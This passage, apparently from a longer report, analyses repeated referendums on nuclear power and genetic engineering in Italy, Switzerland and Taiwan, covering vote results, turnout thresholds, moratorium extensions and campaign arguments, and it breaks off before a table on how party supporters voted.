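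The decrees could cause further disputes because they will return to two subjects of the 1987 referendums. They must specify when a plant needs a region's agreement, when the government can act in the region's place, and whether host areas receive compensation. Sardinia, Tuscany and Umbria opposed the bill when the government consulted the regions in July 2025. Since regions share power over energy with the state, any of them might be able to bring a case like the one that succeeded in 2012.

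Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* sensibly argues that the 2011 vote should not be taken as a permanent measure of public opinion, but that politicians should not dismiss it as outdated either. In Brescia, a province full of steelworks and foundries, 91 per cent of voters had supported repeal, and Lombardy now includes nuclear power in its energy scenarios.

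### Will Italians vote a third time?

Opponents have talked about another referendum. *Ritorno al nucleare* (Limoncelli, 2026) described the debate about one after the Chamber's vote in June. A few days later, on the fifteenth anniversary of the 2011 result, the former environment minister Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio raised the idea in *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (Italpress, 2026). But by early December nobody appeared to have begun collecting signatures.

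There are practical reasons to wait. The decrees will contain the rules on sites and permits, which are a clearer target for a referendum than a list of instructions to the government. Italian law also forbids filing a referendum request in the last year of a parliament's term or in the six months after an election is called. The present term ends in autumn 2027, so a vote before 2028 is unlikely.

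The quorum is a bigger obstacle. Repeal votes on other subjects in 2016, 2022 and 2025 all failed because too few people took part, and turnout in the latest was about 30 per cent. A new campaign against nuclear power would have to get more than 25 million people to vote, as the last one did three months after Fukushima.

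## What did Swiss voters decide about genetic engineering?

The Swiss have voted three times on genetic engineering. In 1992 they approved adding general rules for it to the constitution. In 1998 they rejected a proposal to ban GM animals, the release of GMOs, and patents on GM animals and plants. In 2005 they banned GM crops from Swiss farms for five years. Parliament has since extended that ban to twenty-five years without another referendum.

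### A framework in 1992

The first vote began with a popular initiative that dealt only with humans. The Bundesversammlung, the federal parliament, responded with a counter-proposal to protect people and their environment from abuses of reproductive and gene technology, and the organisers withdrew their own text. On 17 May 1992 the counter-proposal passed by 1,270,816 votes to 450,676 (73.8 per cent), according to Buri, Kühne and colleagues in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 17. Mai 1992*.

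The new article banned human cloning and any change to the human germ line, the genes that parents pass on to their children. For animals and plants, it only required the government to make rules that respected the dignity of every creature and the safety of people, animals and the environment, as *Swiss risk losing role* explains (Nuesch, 1998). Someone who wanted to grow GM maize and someone who wanted to outlaw it could both have voted for that, so the large majority shows that the Swiss wanted rules but not which rules they wanted.

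### What the 1998 initiative would have banned

The Swiss Working Group on Gene Technology (SAG), a coalition of critics, was already collecting signatures for a stricter measure, the Gene Protection Initiative. It had launched the initiative in late April 1992, before the first vote, with the support of 23 organisations concerned with the environment, animals, farming and development aid, according to Benteli (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. The organisers handed in 111,063 valid signatures in October 1993.

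The official voting booklet, Bundesrat (1998), prints the text, which contained three outright bans:

- Nobody could make, acquire or pass on a GM animal.
- Nobody could release a GMO into the environment, which ruled out field trials as well as farming.
- Nobody could patent GM animals or plants, their parts, the methods used on them or the resulting products.

Anyone seeking permission for other genetic work would also have had to prove that it was useful and safe and that there was no alternative, and to explain why it was ethically defensible.

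None of the three bans mentioned research, but the first had no exemption for laboratories, where biologists use mice with altered genes to study diseases. Among the votes on genetic engineering, this one was the closest to a decision on whether a country wanted the research at all. However, the bans would not have stopped all genetic engineering. Work on GM plants indoors and on microbes in production tanks could have continued under rules that parliament would write, and the organisers stressed that all GM medicines would stay legal. Voters also had to give a single answer to all three bans, even if they supported research on GM mice but opposed GM maize.

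Nuesch, a former president of the technical university ETH Zürich, objected most to the burden of proof, because scientists doing basic research don't yet know what they will find and so cannot prove in advance that it will be useful. This is a good argument against any rule that makes researchers show a benefit before they start. He also complained that the initiative would let people with no feeling for research decide its direction. This complaint is less convincing, because the same article praised the "well designed legal framework" of 1992, in which those same people had forbidden scientists to alter the human germ line.

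### The scientists' campaign

The government put forward no counter-proposal. But the lower house of parliament backed a package known as Gen-Lex, which would introduce licences for genetic work, liability for damage, labelling and an ethics commission. Opponents of the initiative could therefore offer voters strict rules instead of bans. The lower house rejected the initiative by 107 votes to 44, and nobody in the upper house voted for it.

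A year before the vote, polls showed the initiative far ahead. The Independent's *Under the microscope* describes how the scientists, who had no experience of talking to the public, began badly and then recovered. About 5,000 of them demonstrated in Zurich, Geneva and other cities. Drug companies organised posters that showed sick children alongside the scientists working to cure them, and a Nobel laureate wrote articles for a popular tabloid.

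The immunologist Rolf Zinkernagel warned that a yes vote would make Swiss biomedical research "third rate". Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that up to 2,000 researchers, on about 500 projects, would be directly affected. Down To Earth's *A vote for alien seeds* reported that industry warned of up to 42,000 lost jobs. That is about 20 times the number of researchers, so the estimate presumably included jobs that would be lost if much of the industry left the country.

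Menzi (2010), in *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative*, calls the campaign the most expensive referendum campaign Switzerland had seen. It ended with a formal complaint to the authorities about several professors who had campaigned against the initiative. Both the scientific and political camps were divided, however. A committee of doctors supported the initiative. The Social Democratic party recommended a yes vote, but its two government ministers argued for a no. The farmers' union opposed it only after long discussions between conventional and organic farmers.

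During the campaign, the opponents moved the argument from farming to medicine. They called the proposal the "gene ban initiative", and Menzi thinks many people voted no to protect medical advances they already had. Those people were partly misinformed, since existing GM medicines were not at risk. But the opponents were right that the ban on altered animals would have hurt research into new medicines. The organisers used frightening images too, and their page in the voting booklet featured giant pigs, tomatoes with fish genes and flies with fourteen eyes.

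On 7 June 1998 the initiative lost by 1,252,302 votes to 624,964, or 66.7 per cent to 33.3, on a turnout of 41 per cent. A majority in every canton voted against it, according to the official result (Bundesrat, 1998). In French-speaking Switzerland 19 per cent voted yes, about half the share elsewhere.

The two sides disagreed about what the no vote meant. Herbert Reutimann, who worked for a government-backed biotechnology programme, told BioWorld, a trade news service, that the public was now known to be "very strongly behind" genetic engineering. Florianne Koechlin, a leader of the yes campaign, blamed the defeat on the focus on medicine and insisted that a very big majority still didn't want GM food or GM farming. Her group was already considering an initiative on farming alone.

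### The moratorium of 2005

Koechlin's claim was tested seven years later. In 2003 parliament turned the Gen-Lex package into a Gene Technology Act, which allowed farmers to grow GM crops under certain conditions. That September, campaigners submitted an initiative to keep Swiss agriculture free of genetic engineering for five years.

This time all the farmers' organisations joined the environmental and consumer groups, according to GMWatch's *Background on "spectacular victory" in Switzerland* (2005), which reprints the campaigners' account. The government, parliament, business and the main centre-right and right-wing parties opposed the initiative. Among scientists, 171 signed a declaration against the moratorium and 96 signed one for it.

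On 27 November 2005 the GM moratorium initiative won 55.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in all 26 cantons, on a turnout of 42 per cent. It was only the fifteenth popular initiative to succeed in modern Swiss history, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping*. Even Basel, home of the big drug and agrochemical companies, narrowly voted yes.

The ban covered less than people often assume.

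| Banned until November 2010 | Still allowed |
|---|---|
| Growing GM plants commercially in farming, forestry or gardening | Laboratory research |
| Using GM animals to produce food or other farm products | Field trials, under strict controls |
| | Importing and selling authorised GM food and animal feed |

A Swiss farmer could therefore feed cows on imported GM soya but not grow it.

Together, the two votes suggest that Koechlin had been right about farming. The yes side gained half a million votes between 1998 and 2005, although turnout hardly changed. In Jura, a rural French-speaking canton, support rose from 28 to 76 per cent. The simplest explanation is that most voters accepted genetic engineering in the laboratory but not in farming. The Swiss approval of stem cell research in 2004 fits this explanation.

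The 2005 proposal also differed in being temporary, and the farmers' union had changed sides, for commercial reasons. According to the review *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries?*, Swiss agriculture had been moving towards organic and less intensive methods since the 1990s, when GMOs became a symbol of industrial farming. The ban cost farmers nothing, because nobody in Switzerland was growing the crops, and they could use it in their advertising.

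### Did the ban change anything?

Swissinfo's *Swiss consumers side with GM opponents* reported that opponents called the moratorium unnecessary because the law already kept GM livestock off farms and required GM plants to undergo a series of tests.

They were probably right for the first five years. Switzerland had no commercial GM crops to stop, and Swiss farmers probably would not have rushed to plant GM maize. Their fields were small, their customers disliked the idea, and few farmers in the European Union were planting it.

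The same opponents who called the moratorium superfluous also said it would be poison for research, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Klaus Ammann, a botanist at the University of Bern who campaigned against it, said he could already see a brain drain among his colleagues. Some scientists may well have taken the result as a sign that they weren't welcome. But the vote also led to new public money for this research, and field trials went ahead. Vandals were a more immediate problem than the moratorium. In 2008 masked attackers destroyed part of a trial of GM wheat near Zurich, and the federal institute Agroscope later set up a guarded site for such experiments.

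The moratorium mattered mainly because it changed the default. Under the 2003 law, a company whose crop met the conditions could have got a permit, and opponents would have had to fight it case by case. From 2005 no crop could qualify, however good the evidence. Ammann predicted that within five years his side would have much better arguments, such as potatoes that resist blight. He was roughly right about the potatoes, which Agroscope has since tested in the field, but Swiss farmers still can't plant them.

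### How five years became twenty-five

Soon after the vote, the government launched a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. Its final report was due in mid-2012, a year and a half after the moratorium was set to end. In 2008 the government therefore proposed extending the moratorium by three years so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure", according to the environment ministry (DETEC) announcement *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* (2008). Parliament agreed, and then kept extending the ban.

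| Decision | Ban runs until | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, 2005 | November 2010 | Time to consider the risks |
| Parliament, 2010 | November 2013 | Time for NRP 59 to finish |
| Parliament, 2013 | End of 2017 | Part of a wider farm policy for 2014 to 2017 |
| Parliament, 2017 | End of 2021 | Doubts about growing GM and ordinary crops side by side |
| Parliament, 2022 | End of 2025 | Open questions about new breeding techniques |
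| Parliament, June 2025 | End of 2030 | Time to write a law on those techniques |

NRP 59 consisted of about thirty projects and cost 12 million francs. In August 2012 it reported no evidence that GM plants harm health or the environment in ways that conventional plants don't. The researchers also thought that GM and conventional crops could coexist in Switzerland at a reasonable cost. But they expected the GM crops then on the market to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit.

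Parliament extended the ban again the following year. The decision could be criticised for ignoring the research that the first extension was meant to wait for, since that research had resolved the question about risk. But the research had also given politicians a reason not to hurry, because the crops would earn farmers too little to justify a dispute with their customers.

After that, the conditions for ending the ban changed. According to a chronology by the Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN), the government said in 2016 that it would draw up a legal framework if consumers became more accepting of GMOs and farmers showed a real interest in them. Parliament accepted the government's proposal to extend the ban but rejected its plan to confine GM crops to designated areas. The scientists had largely been satisfied, but ending the ban now depended on consumers and on farmers, who had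 little reason to show interest in crops they weren't allowed to grow.

The lower house approved the latest extension of the genetic engineering moratorium by 153 votes to 42 in March 2025, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reported. Its committee had first wanted the moratorium to stop at the end of 2027, but the government asked for longer. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety confirms in *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* that parliament settled on the end of 2030, and that the ban still doesn't cover field trials or GM food and feed. Switzerland has so far authorised one GM soya and three GM maize strains for food or feed.

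### Did the voters agree to this?

The voters' ban was a temporary clause in the constitution that lapsed in November 2010. Parliament replaced it with a ban in the Gene Technology Act, an ordinary law. Each extension was an amendment to that act, so opponents could have collected signatures for an optional referendum, but nobody forced one. The biotechnology companies and their allies could surely have found the signatures, and they presumably expected to lose the vote.

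This is a kind of consent, but it comes from the opponents' silence and parliament's authority, not from the 2005 vote, which was on a five-year ban. Campaigners had told people that they weren't against research and only wanted more time to consider the risks, and some voters must have accepted the ban because it was short. If about one in ten yes voters had rejected a twenty-five-year ban, it would have failed.

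The organisers, too, expected the moratorium to end. Two days after winning, they published a list of demands that included rules to protect GM-free farming "after expiration of the moratorium".

Parliament has kept extending the moratorium, and the government has applied it to techniques that didn't exist in 2005, such as CRISPR gene editing, which researchers developed in 2012. No Swiss citizen under 39 has ever voted on the subject.

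Parliament passed the extensions by large majorities, and Swiss voters might well have confirmed every one in a new vote. But they could also have rejected one, as they did in 2003 when they refused to renew the halt to new nuclear plants that they had approved in 1990.

### The law on new breeding techniques

When parliament extended the ban in 2022, it also told the government to draft rules for plants that contain no foreign genes and have a proven benefit for farming, the environment or consumers. The benefit requirement resembles the proof of usefulness that voters refused to impose on researchers in 1998, although it applies to crops for sale. In April 2025 the government opened a public consultation on a separate law for such plants. These plants would still need a permit, but the assessment would depend on the risk.

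The draft has not become law, and the European Union has moved faster. Its new rules require a label only on the seed for many gene-edited plants. According to *Gentech* (Schuller, 2026), a report in the farming newspaper Bauernzeitung, Swiss supporters and opponents agreed in June 2026 only that their country had to respond. The industry association praised the EU rules as friendly to innovation. SAG, now called the Swiss Alliance GMO-free, complained that most gene-edited plants would undergo no risk assessment.

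Bruno Studer, a professor of plant breeding, argues against a separate Swiss path in ETH Zürich's *Bruno Studer, wann kommen in der Schweiz trockentolerante CRISPR-Nutzpflanzen auf den Acker?* (2026). He thinks it would add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange plant material with neighbouring countries. He also points out that breeders have treated plants with radiation or chemicals for more than 75 years, which causes thousands of random mutations. This is legal, and many of today's varieties come from it. A targeted edit of a single gene can produce a change that could also have arisen from such treatment or in nature, and in that case no test of the finished plant can show which method the breeder used.

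That makes the current ban hard to enforce. Importing undeclared GM products into Switzerland is illegal. Ueli Schmezer, a member of parliament who sits on the board of the Association for GMO-free Food, wants the government to develop tests and check imports comprehensively. If Studer is right, tests alone won't be enough for many of these plants. Officials would have to rely on paperwork, but the Union's rules require labels only on seed bags.

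A ban on patents was one of the three main demands of the 1998 initiative, so Studer is only partly right that people argued about risks in the 1990s and argue about patents, market power, transparency and choice today. The opponents kept their objection to patents when the evidence on safety went against them.

### The missing signatures

Schmezer's association had tried to pre-empt parliament with another popular initiative, on food protection, which would have kept controls on GMOs after the moratorium. It had until 3 March 2026 to collect 100,000 signatures. On 18 June the Federal Chancellery, which checks the signatures, announced that the initiative had failed, according to La Télé's *Initiative pour la protection des aliments échoue* (2026). The organisers had submitted 98,200 signatures, of which 96,200 were valid after a recount.

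The association disputes this. Two weeks earlier it had announced a criminal complaint against unknown persons, claiming that at least 5,000 signatures had disappeared during an official recount, according to Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026). Those signatures would have put the initiative over the threshold. The Chancellery said the bundles had included several hundred lists for other initiatives. If the organisers counted those lists as their own, with several names on each, that could explain much of the gap. The association said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court and demanded a full investigation.

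There may be a vote even without an initiative. If parliament passes the breeding law, opponents could force an optional referendum on it with about half as many signatures as the association has just collected. They would have only 100 days, so they would need to collect signatures almost three times as fast as for an initiative, but the farmers, consumer groups and environmentalists who won in 2005 could help. If the law were approved in that referendum, it would be the first time Swiss voters had allowed genetically edited crops.

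## What happens when a country votes on nuclear power again and again?

Switzerland has held nine national votes on nuclear power since 1979, and a tenth is due on 28 February 2027. Taiwan has held four since 2018. No other country has voted more than twice. In both places the majority has changed sides, and the losing side has usually proposed a new question.

### Nine Swiss votes

| Vote | What a yes meant | Yes | Government's advice |
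|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1979 | New plants need the consent of voters nearby and in every canton within 30 km | 48.8% | No |
| May 1979 | New plants need parliament's approval and proof that the country needs the electricity | 68.9% | Yes |
| Sep 1984 | No further plants, and no replacements for old ones | 45.0% | No |
| Sep 1990 | No permits for new plants for ten years | 54.5% | No |
| Sep 1990 | No new plants, and existing ones close as soon as possible | 47.1% | No |
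| May 2003 | Three reactors close within two years, the other two after 30 years of operation | 33.7% | No |
| May 2003 | Another ten-year halt, plus limits on existing reactors | 41.6% | No |
| Nov 2016 | Reactors close after 45 years at most | 45.8% | No |
| May 2017 | No permits for new plants, more support for renewable energy | 58.2% | Yes |

The first initiative would have given people near a planned plant a veto, and it lost by only about 45,000 votes. Parliament had meanwhile tightened the nuclear law. Some opponents of nuclear power thought the new rules were too weak and forced a referendum, but voters approved the rules by more than two to one. In 1984 opponents proposed a ban on building any new nuclear plants and lost again.

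After Chernobyl, Swiss opponents of nuclear power put two separate initiatives to a vote in September 1990. One proposed only a ten-year moratorium. The other, according to the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für den Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie»* (1990), would have permanently banned new reactors and fuel-processing plants and required existing reactors to close. The no campaign, Schweizerisches Aktionskomitee gegen die beiden Atom-Initiativen, argued that both initiatives really aimed to shut down plants that supplied 40 per cent of the country's electricity.

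Voters didn't accept that the moratorium and the phase-out were the same. The moratorium passed by 946,077 votes to 789,209 and won 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes (six small cantons have half a vote each). The phase-out got about 130,000 fewer yes votes and failed. Menzi's *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (2010) describes the result as a pause for thought instead of an immediate exit. The moratorium did the industry little harm, because the last serious project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, had already collapsed after years of protest. The federal government paid the project's owners 350 million francs in compensation.

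The moratorium lapsed in 2000, and its supporters tried to bring it back on 18 May 2003. Voters decided on nine national proposals that day (Bundesrat, 2003). Seven were popular initiatives, and all of them failed, including the two on nuclear power.

The second of these, "MoratoriumPlus", went well beyond the 1990 moratorium. It would also have stopped owners from raising the output of existing reactors. Any reactor older than forty years would have needed parliament's approval for each further ten years of operation, and citizens could have forced a referendum on every extension. Some people who had liked the old moratorium may have disliked these additions. The Swiss rejected the proposal, which would have made repeated votes on reactors routine.

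In 2008 the big electricity companies applied to build three new plants. One was to replace the reactor at Mühleberg in canton Bern, and in February 2011 about 51 per cent of the canton's voters supported the new plant in an advisory vote. The accident at Fukushima began four weeks later. The government suspended the applications within days and decided in May to phase out nuclear power.

Voters then decided separately on existing and new plants. In November 2016 they rejected a proposal to close each reactor after 45 years, which would have shut three of the five in 2017. Six months later they accepted an energy law that banned new plants but let existing ones run for as long as the regulator considered them safe.

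### A settled view or a reaction to events?

Much of this record fits a middle position of keeping existing reactors but building no new ones. Voters rejected all three proposals to close working reactors, in 1990, 2003 and 2016, and twice approved a halt to new ones. But they refused such a halt in 1984 and 2003, so they haven't always held this position.

Support for stopping new plants rose from 45 per cent in 1984 to 54.5 per cent in 1990, fell to 41.6 per cent in 2003 and reached 58.2 per cent in 2017. The two high points followed Chernobyl and Fukushima. Support for closing existing reactors also fell, from 47 per cent to 34 per cent, and then recovered to 46 per cent.

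Stopping new plants was consistently more popular than closing old ones, by 7 points in 1990, 8 points in 2003 and 12 points in 2016–17. The best explanation is probably that the Swiss have a stable ranking of the options, while their general worry about reactors rises and falls. Stopping new plants, the milder option, wins a majority when worry is high but loses when it is low.

The proposals weren't identical, so these comparisons are rough. The 2017 law also paid for renewable energy, and some people must have voted for that and put up with the ban.

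The Swiss may also have been following their government's advice. They voted as it recommended in eight of the nine votes, all except the 1990 moratorium. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government opposes nearly all popular initiatives and voters reject about nine in ten of them. But in 2017 voters and the government both supported the ban, and the government has since changed its mind.

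### The vote of February 2027

The latest dispute started with "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative to amend the constitution so that new nuclear plants could be built. The government opposed the initiative but proposed lifting the ban through an ordinary law instead.

On 15 June 2026 the National Council, the lower house, narrowly sent the bill back. SRF's *Initiative «Blackout stoppen»* attributed the delay to the centre-left. The council narrowly approved the bill on 18 June, and SRF's *AKW-Showdown im Nationalrat* found that three members had changed their votes between the two dates. Two said that the energy minister, Albert Rösti, had persuaded them by promising a report on how to finance new plants. The third, Daniel Sormanni, who sits with Rösti's Swiss People's Party, complained that colleagues had put unacceptable pressure on him all week, even at his desk just before the vote.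 The party replied that he had been free to vote as he liked.

Opponents had until 8 October to force a referendum. By 19 September they had more than 125,000 signatures, over twice as many as they needed, according to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Über 125'000 Unterschriften gegen neue AKW* (2026). The final total was 131,793, according to the campaign Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026). On 28 October the government set the vote for 28 February 2027. The Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre party oppose the law, while the People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and business groups support it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

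Opponents forced the referendum to veto the lifting of the ban on new plants, but a yes vote, which needs only a simple majority, would in effect authorise them. World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026) mentions a September 2024 online poll in which 53 per cent supported lifting the ban, but the poll is too close and too old to predict the result.

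The yes campaign stresses that the law would lift the ban without committing anyone to build a plant, and that safety, cost and location would come up only if a company proposed one. The electricity company BKW belongs to this campaign, yet its head of production has said that new plants aren't realistic in Switzerland under present conditions. She thought one would cost close to the top of the estimated range of 10 to 40 billion francs. Opponents quote her to argue that nobody needs the law. BKW's position is consistent, since a company can want an option it doesn't expect to use, but it means that the Swiss may be arguing about a plant that nobody will offer to build.

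After nine votes, either side can find a precedent that suits it. Opponents claim that voters have already chosen a renewable future three times, in 2017, 2023 and 2024, but only the 2017 vote was about nuclear plants. The other two were on a climate law and an electricity law, and a supporter of reactors could have voted for both. They also leave out the votes of 1984 and 2003, when majorities refused to stop the construction of new plants.

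Either result could lead to another vote. The organisers of the blackout initiative withdrew it only conditionally, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»*. If voters reject the law, the initiative can therefore go to a vote of its own, which would require a double majority. If they accept the law, any company that wants to build will still need a general licence from parliament, and opponents can force a referendum on that too.

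### Taiwan's first vote and the phase-out that survived it

Of Taiwan's two main parties, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has long wanted a "nuclear-free homeland", while the Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang, wants reactors. After the DPP won the presidency and parliament in 2016, it amended the Electricity Act to require all nuclear plants to stop operating by 2025.

In November 2018 a citizens' petition put this sentence to a vote, and 59 per cent voted to repeal it. The deadline lost its legal force within days. But the government kept the phase-out as its goal, and the reactors continued to close one after another.

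It could do this because the vote removed a deadline but didn't require anyone to keep a reactor running. Another law, the Basic Environment Act of 2002, still required the government to work towards a nuclear-free country. Each reactor also had a forty-year licence, and its owner, the state company Taipower, had to apply for an extension at least five years before it expired. That date had already passed for most of the reactors. In January 2019 the economics ministry ruled out extensions, citing these rules, opposition from local governments and the lack of anywhere to put the waste.

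Taiwan's government had a good legal case, but politically it took advantage of a narrow question. The petition's organizers obviously wanted the reactors to keep running, and most yes voters must have known that. Unlike Italy's politicians after 1987, the government did only the minimum the vote required.

In December 2021 voters decided on the next, more specific petition, which was to start up Lungmen, a plant near Taipei whose construction had begun in 1999. One government had stopped the work in 2000 and restarted it a few months later, and another had mothballed the nearly finished plant in 2014. This time 53 per cent voted no. The two results are compatible, since someone can want to keep reactors that have run for decades and still distrust a new one with such a history.

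By 2025 the DPP had lost its majority in parliament. In May the opposition changed the law to let reactors run for another twenty years, but the last one, at Maanshan in the south, shut down four days later when its licence expired. Parliament then called a referendum on restarting it.

### How 74 per cent lost and 62 per cent won

The larger majority lost because it fell short of Taiwan's approval threshold, a quarter of the electorate. The 2026 figures are the full count reported in *743萬票同意 廢除非核家園公投通過* (陳, 2026).

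| | Nov 2018 | Dec 2021 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Repeal the 2025 deadline? | Start Lungmen? | Restart Maanshan? | End the nuclear-free policy? |
| Yes votes | 5,895,560 | 3,804,755 | 4,341,432 | 7,434,677 |
| No votes | 4,014,215 | 4,262,451 | 1,511,693 | 4,557,768 |
| Yes votes needed | 4,939,267 | 4,956,367 | 5,000,523 | 5,000,959 |
| Yes, share of valid votes | 59.5% | 47.2% | 74.2% | 62.0% |
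| Yes, share of electorate | 29.8% | 19.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| With nationwide local elections | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

To meet the threshold, yes votes must equal at least 25% of the electorate. In August 2025, 74.2% of valid votes were yes, but only 29.3% of the electorate cast valid votes. Yes votes therefore equaled 21.7% of the electorate, and the proposal fell 659,091 votes short. It would have passed if about 890,000 more people had voted and split in the same way. In November 2026, the yes share was lower, at 62.0%, but 60.0% of the electorate cast valid votes, so yes votes equaled 37.2% of the electorate.

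The threshold therefore matters only when turnout is low, because if more than half the electorate casts valid votes, any majority is more than a quarter of the electorate. At the 2026 turnout, a bare majority would have been enough, but in August 2025 the yes side would have needed more than 85 per cent of the valid votes.

The difference in turnout came mostly from the date. In 2018 people voted in the referendum and local elections on the same day. After losing those elections badly, the DPP changed the law so that referendums were held separately. In 2025 the opposition restored the option of a joint date, according to Joule Post. The next nuclear referendum was held alongside the local elections on 28 November 2026, and turnout rose from 29.5 to 62.8 per cent.

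Between the two votes, the yes side gained 3.09 million votes and the no side 3.05 million. If the people who had voted in 2025 did not change their minds, the new voters split almost evenly. So there is no sign that many people switched to supporting nuclear power in those fifteen months. The local elections brought out millions of people who had stayed at home the year before, and the yes votes from about half of them were enough to pass the proposal.

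This also means that 74 per cent was a poor measure of support. Many opponents had no reason to vote in August 2025 on a proposal that was likely to miss the threshold. The 62 per cent of 2026 is a better estimate, although the question was different. Some reports give lower figures because they appeared before the count was complete. For example, Voltgrid News' *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum Clears Threshold* (2026) put the yes vote at 5.04 million early in the evening, about 35,000 above the threshold. Officials finished counting two minutes before midnight, according to 东南网's *国民党“废除非核家园公投”通过，郑丽文：不能因意识形态而掉队* (2026).

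### What Taiwan's government must do now

Nationalist members of parliament proposed the 2026 question, parliament adopted it on 14 August, and the election commission approved it two weeks later, according to Focus Taiwan's *CEC approves nuclear policy referendum, rejects caning, traffic fine proposals* (2026). In World Nuclear News' translation, the question was whether people supported using nuclear power to help the economy "as a means of abolishing the 'nuclear-free homeland' energy policy".

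The wording is odd because it ties nuclear power to a promise of economic growth and names no plant. A yes could mean restarting Maanshan, finishing Lungmen or building something new. The two earlier questions about particular plants were much clearer. But the broad wording also made this a question about the policy itself, which closed the loophole the government had used after 2018.

Under the Referendum Act, the authorities must now carry out the result, and for two years the executive may not change the policy voters approved. This restriction lasts past the January 2028 presidential election, so it will also bind the next government for a few months. Su Yen-tu, a legal scholar cited by Voltgrid News, adds that a vote on policy does not change any statute. The nuclear-free goal stays in the Basic Environment Act and in a climate law until parliament removes it, which the Nationalists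 and their allies could do with their majority.

Taiwan's existing laws don't prevent a restart of nuclear power. Nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy* (2026) says that nuclear power was never illegal there, only contrary to government policy, and that the last plant could run again in two years. Supporters of nuclear power estimate that a restart would take 18 months to three years, while opponents estimate five to ten years.

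On the night of the vote the cabinet said it respected the result but would still judge nuclear power by three conditions: safety, a solution for the waste, and a social consensus. The Nationalists' leader, Cheng Li-wun, demanded a full restart as soon as possible and hoped the vote would create a new consensus after 30 to 40 years of quarrels. An alliance of anti-nuclear groups replied that voters had not given the government permission to ignore costs and risks. The result does not justify Cheng's timetable or an indefinite wait for consensus. If 62 per cent on a high turnout isn't a consensus, no referendum could produce one, and a government could use the third condition to postpone a restart for as long as it likes.

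The DPP had already begun to change its policy in practice. President Lai Ching-te said in March 2026 that work would start on reopening Maanshan and another plant, Kuosheng. On 24 September the nuclear regulator approved Taipower's restart plan for Maanshan, though further safety assessments must follow. Taiwan's government continued its phase-out after the 2018 vote passed and began to reverse it after the 2025 vote failed, so neither result determined policy in the way its legal status would suggest.

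### The case for asking again

A repeat vote lets a changed electorate reconsider an earlier decision. Swiss voters under about 27 were too young to vote on the energy law in 2017, but in February they will be able to confirm or end its ban on new nuclear plants. Parliament has kept extending the ban on GM crops without a second vote, so people who were too young for the first have not had the same chance.

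Campaigners have also used each defeat to write a better proposal. The Swiss phase-out initiative of 1990 gave no dates, the one in 2003 gave early dates, and the one in 2016 let each reactor run for 45 years. Support rose by 12 points between the last two, although Fukushima probably contributed more to this than the drafting did. It is harder to show that voters learned much about reactors. The questions don't always improve, either. Taiwan's became vaguer, partly because the law bars the same proposal from returning within two years, so the Nationalists couldn't repeat their question about Maanshan.

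### What it costs

Repeated votes are hardest on those who want to build nuclear plants. Swiss opponents estimate that a new plant would take at least twenty years to deliver electricity. The Swiss have voted on nuclear power roughly once a decade since 1979, counting votes close together as one round. A company would therefore need to win the first vote and then perhaps two more before the plant earned anything. If it had a 60 per cent chance each time, and the results were independent, its chance of winning all three would be about one in five. Real results aren't independent, because people tend to stick to their views and a half-built plant gains supporters. Still, permission has to last for decades to be useful, while a ban can be effective within a few years by driving investors away.

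Taiwan's Lungmen nuclear plant cost nearly 300 billion Taiwan dollars, or roughly nine billion US dollars, and never produced electricity. The 2021 referendum came too late to cause most of that loss, since successive governments had already stopped, resumed and again stopped the work. Frequent policy changes can ruin a project with or without referendums.

There is less evidence that voters get tired of the subject. Swiss turnout was 50 per cent in February 1979, 50 per cent in 2003 and 43 per cent in 2017, with no steady decline. Taiwan's turnout fell from 55 to 41 to 30 per cent over three votes, then rose to 63 per cent when the vote coincided with elections again, which suggests that the fall had more to do with timing than fatigue. Even then, about 567,000 people, or 4.5 per cent of those who took part, cast ballots that counted for neither side.

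The Taiwanese figures suggest a more serious problem, which is that when turnout decides the result, whoever sets the date has a good deal of power over it. After losing a referendum, the DPP separated referendums from elections, and the opposition reunited them once it controlled parliament. Both sides had respectable arguments. Separate dates avoid the queues of 2018, when voters faced ten referendum questions, while joint dates bring in people who would otherwise not vote. But each party also chose the rule that helped it. Switzerland largely avoids this problem because it has no turnout threshold, and the government reserves several Sundays a year for national votes long before anyone knows what will be on the ballot.

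## What decided how people voted?

Most of the evidence comes from Switzerland, where researchers have interviewed a sample of citizens after every national vote since 1977. Three of these surveys cover attempts to restrict a technology. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (Hardmeier and Scheiwiller, 1998) covers the Gene Protection Initiative (1,005 interviews). *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005* (Hirter and Linder, 2005) covers the moratorium on GM farming (1,015 interviews). *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (Lutz and Lebert, 2017) covers the proposal to close reactors after 45 years (1,578 interviews).

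People don't always describe themselves honestly in such interviews. In 2016, 15 per cent of those who said they never vote also said that illness, holidays or something similar had kept them from voting this time. The reasons people give for voting yes or no may be just as unreliable.

### Did people follow their parties?

In all three votes a yes meant restricting the technology. The table shows how many of each party's supporters voted yes.

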